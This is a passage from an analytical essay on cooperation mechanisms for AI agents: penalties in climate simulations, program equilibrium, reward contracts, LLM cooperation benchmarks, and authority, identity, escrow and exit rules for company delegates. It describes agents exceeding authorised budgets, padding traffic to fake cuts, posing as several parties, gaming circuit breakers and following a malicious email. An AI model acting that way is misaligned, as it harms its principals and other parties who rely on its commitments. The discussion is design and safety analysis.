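Without a penalty, the agents did worse than a fixed policy of equal effort, which would have cost the group 87.1. With a low penalty they did better than that policy, although they broke between 5 and 15 of 69 commitments. With a medium penalty they broke none. With a high penalty they also kept their commitments but accepted much less demanding ones, which fits Barrett's warning about strong enforcement.

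The link between the agreements and the climate is less clear. Warming was about as low with the high penalty as with the others, even though the agents had accepted much less, so some of the reduction may not have come from the agreements. Moll-Elsborg and her co-authors didn't include learning agents that couldn't negotiate, so their finding that non-binding agreements do little rests on the comparison with fixed policies. They describe the work as a proof of concept, which is all that three runs with identical agents can support.

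### Programs that read each other

A penalty gives agents a reason to keep a promise they have made. In program equilibrium, an idea Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, each player instead submits a computer program that acts for it and can read the other programs' code before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) defines a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

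In the two-country example, each country could submit a program that mitigates at 0.6 if the other country's program is identical and at 0.3 otherwise. If both submit this program, each gets 0.748. A country that submits anything else faces a partner that mitigates at 0.3, so it can get at most 0.721. The countries therefore cooperate in a single round, without penalties or any prospect of meeting again, as long as neither can override its program afterwards.

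This program is fragile. If one country's programmer adds a blank line, the two texts no longer match and both countries fall back to 0.3. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes two more flexible versions. The first checks whether the other program does the same thing, even if its text is different. The second searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

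Readable code makes good outcomes possible but doesn't guarantee them. Both countries could submit a program that always mitigates at 0.3, and neither would gain by changing its program alone. As with conditional offers, the players still have to find a good equilibrium.

Heitzig and colleagues note that their mechanism can be seen as a program equilibrium among a restricted class of programs. A conditional commitment function responds only to the other parties' contributions and can't inspect how they reached their decisions. Two unrestricted programs may never finish if each runs the other to predict its output. Commitment functions avoid this problem because a shared rule works out the contributions, so neither program has to run the other.

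*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that more general conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Commitments written in different ways may also be incompatible. A commitment function reveals much less, since the other parties only need to know what its maker will contribute under which conditions.

Language models have made it easier to test these ideas, because they can write and interpret programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models submit programs that received the opponent's code as input. In two-player games, the models wrote programs that analysed this code and adapted to it. This skill is important for conditional cooperation, but a program could equally use it to find opponents to exploit.

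*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs. This avoids the need for an exact match, but the interpreter can make mistakes. An agent might cooperate with a program that only looks cooperative, or refuse to cooperate with one that would have cooperated.

### Contracts between learning agents

Agents can also change one another's incentives by promising rewards. Haupt, Christoffersen, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this approach in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024). Their agents could agree to binding transfers of reward that depended on each agent's actions. The transfers only move reward between agents, so the contract doesn't need reward from an outside source.

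In the two-country example, the countries could agree that a country mitigating at less than 0.6 pays the other 0.03. A country gains at most 0.027 by doing less, so mitigating at 0.6 becomes the better choice whether or not the other country does the same. If one country mitigates at 0.6 and the other falls back to 0.3, the first gets 0.694 plus the payment, or 0.724, which is more than the 0.721 it would get without an agreement.

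Some versions of these contracts rule out equilibria that are inefficient for the group, according to *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 2024 paper for this result. Few of the mechanisms described so far can guarantee this. However, the gains may be very unequal. If country 1 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can add a signing fee of 0.026. Country 2 would then get 0.722, barely more than without a contract, and country 1 would get 0.774.

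Requiring both sides to accept an agreement also matters. Tewolde's group cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie (2005) that players can't reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma if each can commit to payments without the other's agreement. In later work, players therefore committed to payments in small steps, or a contract took effect only after the players accepted it.

### Language models with contracts and mediators

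Yocum and co-authors (2023) and Yan and co-authors (2024) ran early tests of contracts between language-model agents. *CoopEval*, a broader comparison, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a three-player public goods game. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions.

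In the public goods game, each of the three players had one point. Contributions grew by half and were shared equally among the group, so a player who contributed a point got back half a point from it. Everyone ended with 1.5 points if all three contributed and 1 point if nobody did.

When the models could use contracts, each first proposed one. They then voted, and the winning contract took effect only if every player accepted it. The players then chose their actions freely, and the software enforced only the payments. In another version, the models proposed and voted on a mediator, a published rule that acts for the players who delegate their decision to it. For example, a mediator might contribute for all three players if all three delegate, and otherwise contribute for none. This works like a threshold pledge, and a player who delegates risks nothing if the others refuse.

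The table gives results averaged over the four games. On this scale, 0% is the payoff if nobody cooperates and 100% is the payoff if everyone does. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

| Rule | What the software enforced | Average payoff | After better models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no mechanism | Nothing | 7% | 2% |
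| Repeated play with the same partners | Nothing | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with information about their past | Nothing | 23–32% | not calculated |
| Mediator | The actions of players who delegated | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | The agreed payments | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. GPT-4o contributed in about a fifth of its decisions in the public goods game and cooperated about half the time in the other games. The models therefore cooperated mainly when it was in their interest, and they mostly explained their choices by referring to their own payoffs.

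Mediators and contracts scored high for different reasons. A player that delegated to a mediator could no longer break its promise, so the software produced the cooperation. A player that accepted a contract could still refuse to cooperate, but it would have to pay a penalty. In repeated play, the software enforced nothing, and players cooperated because their partners could respond in the next round. None of these conditions tested whether a language model keeps a promise that it could break without consequence.

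Contracts worked especially well in the public goods game. In 94% of cases, the proposed contract would have made contributing at least as good as withholding, whatever the others did. When all players had delegated to a mediator, the proposed mediator gave them reason to keep delegating about 22% less often than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because some models designed poor mediators. Mediators, the mechanism tested that was most similar to a threshold pledge, therefore gave weaker results than contract payments, partly because of the models' proposals rather than the rule itself.

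Payoffs also differed greatly between players, which the averages don't show. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% of the payoff from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 56%. Gemini could exceed 100% only because contracts move points from one player to another. Tewolde and colleagues report that Claude was sometimes overly generous. A person relying on such an agent might get little from an agreement that benefited the group as a whole.

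The near-perfect scores in the last column come from a population in which the models that handled the mechanism badly had mostly disappeared. Organisations that use AI agents may not switch so readily to the best-performing models, and one weak model can prevent an agreement that needs everyone.

### Prompts and model versions

When no mechanism was in place, the models in *CoopEval* defected partly because the researchers had told them to maximise their own points. This is a sensible way to test whether a mechanism can make selfish agents cooperate, but the results don't predict what a model would do if its user asked it to be fair or gave it no goal. Other researchers have made models cooperate more by using prompts that describe a more altruistic character, but an agent's partners can't rely on its user to choose such a prompt.

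Results also vary by model. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. *CoopEval* found that newer models without reasoning also free-ride, so the difference between the two types may already have narrowed. All six of its models came out in 2024 or 2025, and GPT-4o, the oldest, did much worse with contracts and mediators than most of the others.

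Language models are also poor substitutes for people in these experiments. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that ten of eleven models did not reproduce the usual decline in human contributions over time. People tend to contribute more when they can pay to punish free-riders, but final-round contributions were lower with this option in four of the nine models for which the researchers could make the comparison, in one case by 53% of the amount players could contribute.

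That result doesn't contradict the benefit of moderate penalties in the climate simulation, where the software imposed a known penalty for breaking a specific commitment. In the punishment experiment, the models had to decide whether to punish, and two of them never did. The result is still a reason to test a penalty on the models that will face it instead of assuming they will respond as people do.

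### Matching has hardly been tested

None of these experiments tested a matching rate. The closest were the step-shaped offers in RICE-N and the paired promises about methane, but neither reduced the price of each further unit, as matching does. Matching seems to have hardly been tested with artificial agents.

The three-player game in *CoopEval* would be a useful first test of matching commitments. Each player gets half a point for each point in the pot, so a player gains by contributing if the other two each match at a rate above 0.5. If only one player offers to match, it needs a rate above 1 to persuade anyone to contribute, and would then put in more than it got back. If two players each offer a rate of 0.6, the third gains 0.1 for each point it contributes unconditionally, and the other two gain 0.5 each. The agents would have to work out that matching benefits them only if at least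 two of them offer it.

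## What AI delegates would need to use these mechanisms

In the *CoopEval* experiments, the researchers knew who the players were, counted their contributions and ran the software that enforced their contracts. An AI delegate is an agent that negotiates or acts for a particular person or organisation, its principal. When it deals with strangers' delegates, nobody automatically identifies the parties, counts contributions or enforces contracts.

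Suppose four companies' delegates each send 100 requests a second to a service that can handle 280. Together they need to cut 120, and they file these offers:

| Delegate | Offered cut | Condition: total cuts reach | Requests a second after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 120 | 70 |
| B | 30 | 120 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 110 | 60 |
| D | 20 | 60 | 80 |

The offers add up to 120, so every condition holds and the load falls to 280.

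Whether this is worthwhile depends on how the service handles overload. Suppose an overloaded service completes only 200 requests a second, because it wastes capacity on requests that time out, and completes the same share of each delegate's requests. Without cuts, each delegate gets 50 requests completed a second. With them, A and B get 70, C gets 60 and D gets 80. If C went back to sending 100 while the others kept cutting, it would get 62.5, so it has a small incentive to free-ride. But C's withdrawal releases the others from their pledges, and when they also go back to sending 100, C gets 50.

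The example is an analogy with the agreements between countries, and nobody seems to have tested anything like it with delegates of different organisations. There is more evidence for the underlying problem. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents that share a daily allowance for a service could use it up early and leave all their tasks unfinished. It also cites simulations by Piatti and co-authors in which language models usually exhausted a shared resource quickly, although they could have used it sustainably.

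### Authority to make the promise

Before the others rely on C's offer, they need to know that C's company has authorised it. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which user it acts for, and that the user has permitted the specific action. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends digital access tokens that name the user and the agent separately, so that the agent doesn't have to impersonate its user. Software can check a token and the exact limits of the permission almost instantly.

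This works less well if C passes the job to another agent, which passes it to a third. *AI Identity* (2026) finds no production-ready standard that lets every service along such a chain trace the authority back to the original person. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a project for NIST, the US standards institute, but leaves for later external agents from untrusted sources, which are the agents the four companies would be dealing with. NIST then published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the document acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten tenets.

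Each delegate's offer has to be checked against what its company has authorised before the offers take effect. Suppose C's company has authorised a cut of at most 30, but its delegate offers 40. If software lowers the offer to 30 before combining it with the others, the total is only 110, and A and B drop out, then C and D. Nobody has cut anything yet, so the four can try again. If the mistake is found only after the offers take effect, A, B and D have already made their cuts and the service is still overloaded, at 290.

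Written instructions do not reliably limit what AI delegates agree to. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buyer agents to reject any deal above their budget. The agents still accepted such deals in 0.36% to 11.76% of cases, depending on the model. All of these failures occurred when the budget was below the retail price. Newer models may do better. But if each of four delegates had a 2% chance of overpromising, and their mistakes were independent, about 8% of agreements would contain at least one invalid offer.

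A limit is safer when software outside the model enforces it. In *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, software checks each commitment's price and currency against the owner's policy before the agent can sign. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a similar pilot with real businesses in Singapore, where an agent bought digital services and the payment system enforced its limits. Both examples involve purchases, so they apply to conditional offers only by analogy.

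A delegate can also overcommit by making several promises, each within its limit. If C's company allows total cuts of 40 across all the services it uses, C's delegate could promise 40 to users of one service and 40 to users of another. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by reserving part of the total limit before each transaction goes ahead. With conditional offers, someone has to decide when to reserve that capacity. Reserving it when each offer is made blocks other offers that might have succeeded, while waiting until the conditions hold risks two offers taking effect at once and together exceeding the limit.

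If an unauthorised promise gets through anyway, the law determines who bears the loss. When a human representative exceeds their authority, the principal is generally not bound unless it approves the deal afterwards or gave the other side reason to believe that the representative had the authority. Lawyers and courts would have to apply this rule to AI delegates by analogy, because the law of delegation developed with people such as estate agents in mind, as speakers noted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The injured party can often sue a human representative but not an AI agent, which has no legal personality or money of its own. The four companies would do better to agree in advance that offers above a delegate's authority are void, and that the delegate's principal pays for any harm if a faulty check lets one through.

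### What the principal should control

C's company should be able to cap the size of any one cut, the total across all agreements, the money at risk and how long a promise lasts. It should also be able to restrict what its delegate bargains over, so that a delegate authorized to reduce requests can't offer customer data instead.

For larger commitments, the company needs a veto. Reid and colleagues recommend human approval before an agent makes an irreversible or high-value transaction. C's company might let its delegate offer up to 30 without approval, require approval for anything between 30 and 40, and forbid more. The company has to use its veto before the offer enters the calculation, because the others can't rely on a promise it can still veto. It also shouldn't require approval for every offer. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, warns of consent exhaustion, where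 people get so many requests for permission that they stop considering them properly.

A delegate may treat its limit as a target. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, buyer agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and many readily told the seller their budget. If C's delegate reveals that it can cut 40, the others have little reason to settle for 30. One solution is for the delegate to prove cryptographically that an offer is within its authority without revealing the limit. Reid and colleagues describe proofs of this kind for other claims, such as having enough money to pay.

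*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that Walmart already uses negotiating agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. In the paper's own tests, agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but a high agreement rate doesn't show that delegates are getting good terms. The result also concerns supply contracts, where the two sides don't have to coordinate with several other parties.

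### A shared measure and an honest baseline

A request could be a quick lookup or an hour-long job. If the agreement counts each as one request, C can drop 40 lookups, put more work into its remaining requests and strain the service as much as before. The service can measure processing time instead, which is much easier than comparing one country's carbon tax with another's building standards.

The delegates also have to mean the same thing by the same words. Reid and colleagues recommend shared definitions and a standard message format, but warn that agents can still interpret the same field differently. One delegate might read a cut of "30" as an average over an hour, and another as a limit that applies every second. The EU had a similar but larger problem with "comparable" efforts.

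Heitzig and colleagues expect later parties to adopt a measure compatible with the one earlier parties used, because otherwise their offers won't trigger anyone else's. That would help delegates converge, though perhaps on a measure that suits whoever filed first.

As in the theory of matching, a party gains by exaggerating its baseline. This is very easy for a delegate, whereas a country would have to burn real fuel to inflate its emissions. If D sends 20 extra, pointless requests a second for a week, it can then "cut" 20 from 120 and go on sending the 100 it always needed. The others make their promised cuts, and the total load is 300 requests a second instead of 280.

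The service's records from before anyone proposed an agreement would show a sudden increase in requests. They don't help with a new delegate, or with one that has always padded its traffic in case of a future agreement. The agreement could instead set final limits of 70, 70, 60 and 80. Checking compliance would then not require a baseline, but each delegate could still exaggerate its needs when negotiating its limit. A small charge for every request would at least give delegates a reason not to pad their traffic.

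### Verified actions and false identities

The service can count what each delegate sends, so nobody has to rely on the delegates' own reports. The NIST tenets also call for records of an agent's actions that the agent can't alter. Governments wait months or years for emissions data, but the service could publish the four totals every second.

However, the count covers only the traffic that the service can attribute to a delegate, so D's company could send its missing 20 requests through a reseller. The service's operator may also earn more from higher traffic, in which case the delegates might want an independent auditor.

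One party can also pose as several. If the service divides its capacity equally between four delegates, each gets 70 requests a second. If D's company registers three extra delegates, each of the seven gets 40, and the company gets 160 in total. The company could also invent a delegate E with a false history of sending 20 requests a second, and have E promise to stop. D could then keep sending 100, and the recorded cuts would still add up to 120.

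Telling whether pledges come from separate parties is harder with software agents than in diplomacy, where one country can't pose as several. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which about 1.5 million agents had only around 17,000 people behind them. Checking each agent's credentials is not enough because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, an attacker can control many identities that are each valid.

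*SAGA* (2025) proposes a system in which only users can register agents, each agent must have a unique identity, and a copy keeps the identity and permissions of the original. A delegate therefore can't gain extra identities by copying itself. For the four companies, the rule would also have to count all agents of the same principal as one party. That requires a trusted registry, whose operator would still have to decide whether two subsidiaries of one company are separate principals.

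### Enforcement, deposits and escrow

The simplest way to enforce the agreement is for the service to block A's requests above 70 a second and the others' requests above their own limits. But an operator with that power could set quotas or charge for requests without any conditional offers, and Reid and colleagues recommend such controls for shared resources. An equal quota of 70 each would also prevent the overload. Conditional offers are more useful when the operator doesn't know whose work is urgent, or when no single operator controls the resource.

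Without direct control, the delegates could pay deposits. Suppose C breaks its promise and the others need a minute to notice. C gets 2.5 extra requests completed each second, or 150 in total. If each is worth one cent, C gains $1.50, so losing a slightly larger deposit would deter it. Deposits matter most when C has nearly finished its work and won't be there when the agreement collapses. Faster detection reduces the deposit needed, which is an advantage over climate treaties.

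Covering compensation would take a much larger deposit than deterrence does. During that minute, A and B each lose 26.25 completed requests a second and D loses 30, for a total loss of $49.50. A $2 deposit would deter a delegate that calculates correctly, but it wouldn't cover the harm caused by a faulty one.

Agents already make purchases through escrow, in which a third party or a program holds money until a condition is met. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a live system where the client pays into a shared escrow contract, which pays the provider, after fees, when the job succeeds and refunds the client if it fails or expires. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) adds a spending cap for the buyer's agent and a period in which a party can challenge the outcome, with an optional arbiter. But *Quantifying Trust* (2026) says agents' transactions still have no standard settlement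 system, and proposes one that covers collateral, claims and reimbursement.

With escrow, the parties have to trust the evaluator who decides whether each has done its part, rather than trust each other. *SoK* (2026) warns that a provider could bribe the evaluator or secretly run it. The four-delegate agreement would be easier to put in escrow than many ordinary jobs, because counting requests requires less judgement than assessing the quality of a report.

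Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, go further by preventing breaches. The agent works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, and every action it requests must come with a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. A small program checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct. In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip with a budget of €2,000 and may send a passport only to the consulate. It can't exceed the budget or send the passport elsewhere, even if a malicious email tells it to. The agency receives a €300 escrow payment when the agent proves that the trip is booked and the visa granted. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the money goes back to the family.

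Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the contract holds whatever the agent does, which is a stronger guarantee than a good test score. The proof assumes that the Airlock works correctly, that the tools are described accurately and that the contract expresses what the parties wanted. It also covers only one agent under one contract. The Airlock could presumably hold C to 60 requests a second, but C's obligation depends on what A, B and D have promised. Another program would have to combine the offers, write four linked contracts and change them all when one party leaves. Ciliberto's group has not proved that this larger system works.

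### Revision, exit and chain withdrawals

If D leaves the agreement but keeps using the service, the remaining offers total 100. That is too little for A, B or C, so every offer fails and the load jumps from 280 to 400. Canada had to give a year's notice before leaving the Kyoto Protocol, but delegates could all withdraw within a second, before any of their principals knew something had gone wrong.

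Fallback offers can stop the collapse partway. If A, B and C had each also offered to cut 10 if the total reached 30, they would still make those cuts, but the remaining load of 370 would still overload the service. If it then completes only 200 requests a second, as assumed earlier, A, B and C would get about 49 each, slightly less than the 50 they would get with no cuts at all, and D would get 54. Their fallback offers are therefore exploitable. They would make sense only if the service slowed down gradually, so that every request removed helped a little.

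A, B and C could instead replace D's contribution by cutting 40 each. But A and B can't include this in their original offers, because they would owe 40 even if D stayed. They would have to make new offers after D had left, and D would get all 100 of its requests completed instead of 80. If D expected this, it would have a good reason to leave.

A notice period is probably safer. D's cut could remain binding for ten minutes after D announced it was leaving, which would give the others time to make new offers or alert their principals. The agreement could also limit how fast anyone returns to normal. If each delegate could raise its rate by only 10 requests per second each minute, C would take four minutes to get back to 100, and the service would have some warning. The drawback is that delegates who have lost the benefit of the agreement must keep some of their cuts in the meantime.

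Reid and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers for shared resources, which first slow users down and then pause the whole system if necessary. They recommend keeping the trigger levels secret so that agents can't game them. Secrecy suits an emergency brake run by the operator, but the program that combines delegates' offers needs access to their conditions, and a delegate can't plan around an obligation whose trigger is hidden from it.

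NIST wants agents' access to be temporary and revocable, which is sensible if someone hijacks a delegate. But if revoking D's authority also cancels D's promises, its company can escape any agreement by doing so. If the promises remain binding, a company may have to honour what a hijacked delegate agreed to. A reasonable compromise would be to stop new promises immediately, let existing ones run for a short fixed term, and release the company early only if an independent party confirms the hijacking or the company gives up its deposit.

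An agreement should also distinguish a decision to leave from a technical fault. If D's access token expires overnight, its offer could disappear and release the other three, although D's company never meant to withdraw. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one safeguard, which lets an agent authorised by several parties keep its access as long as one independent chain of authority remains valid. D has only one principal, so it would need something simpler, such as a few extra minutes to renew the token while its cut stays in force.
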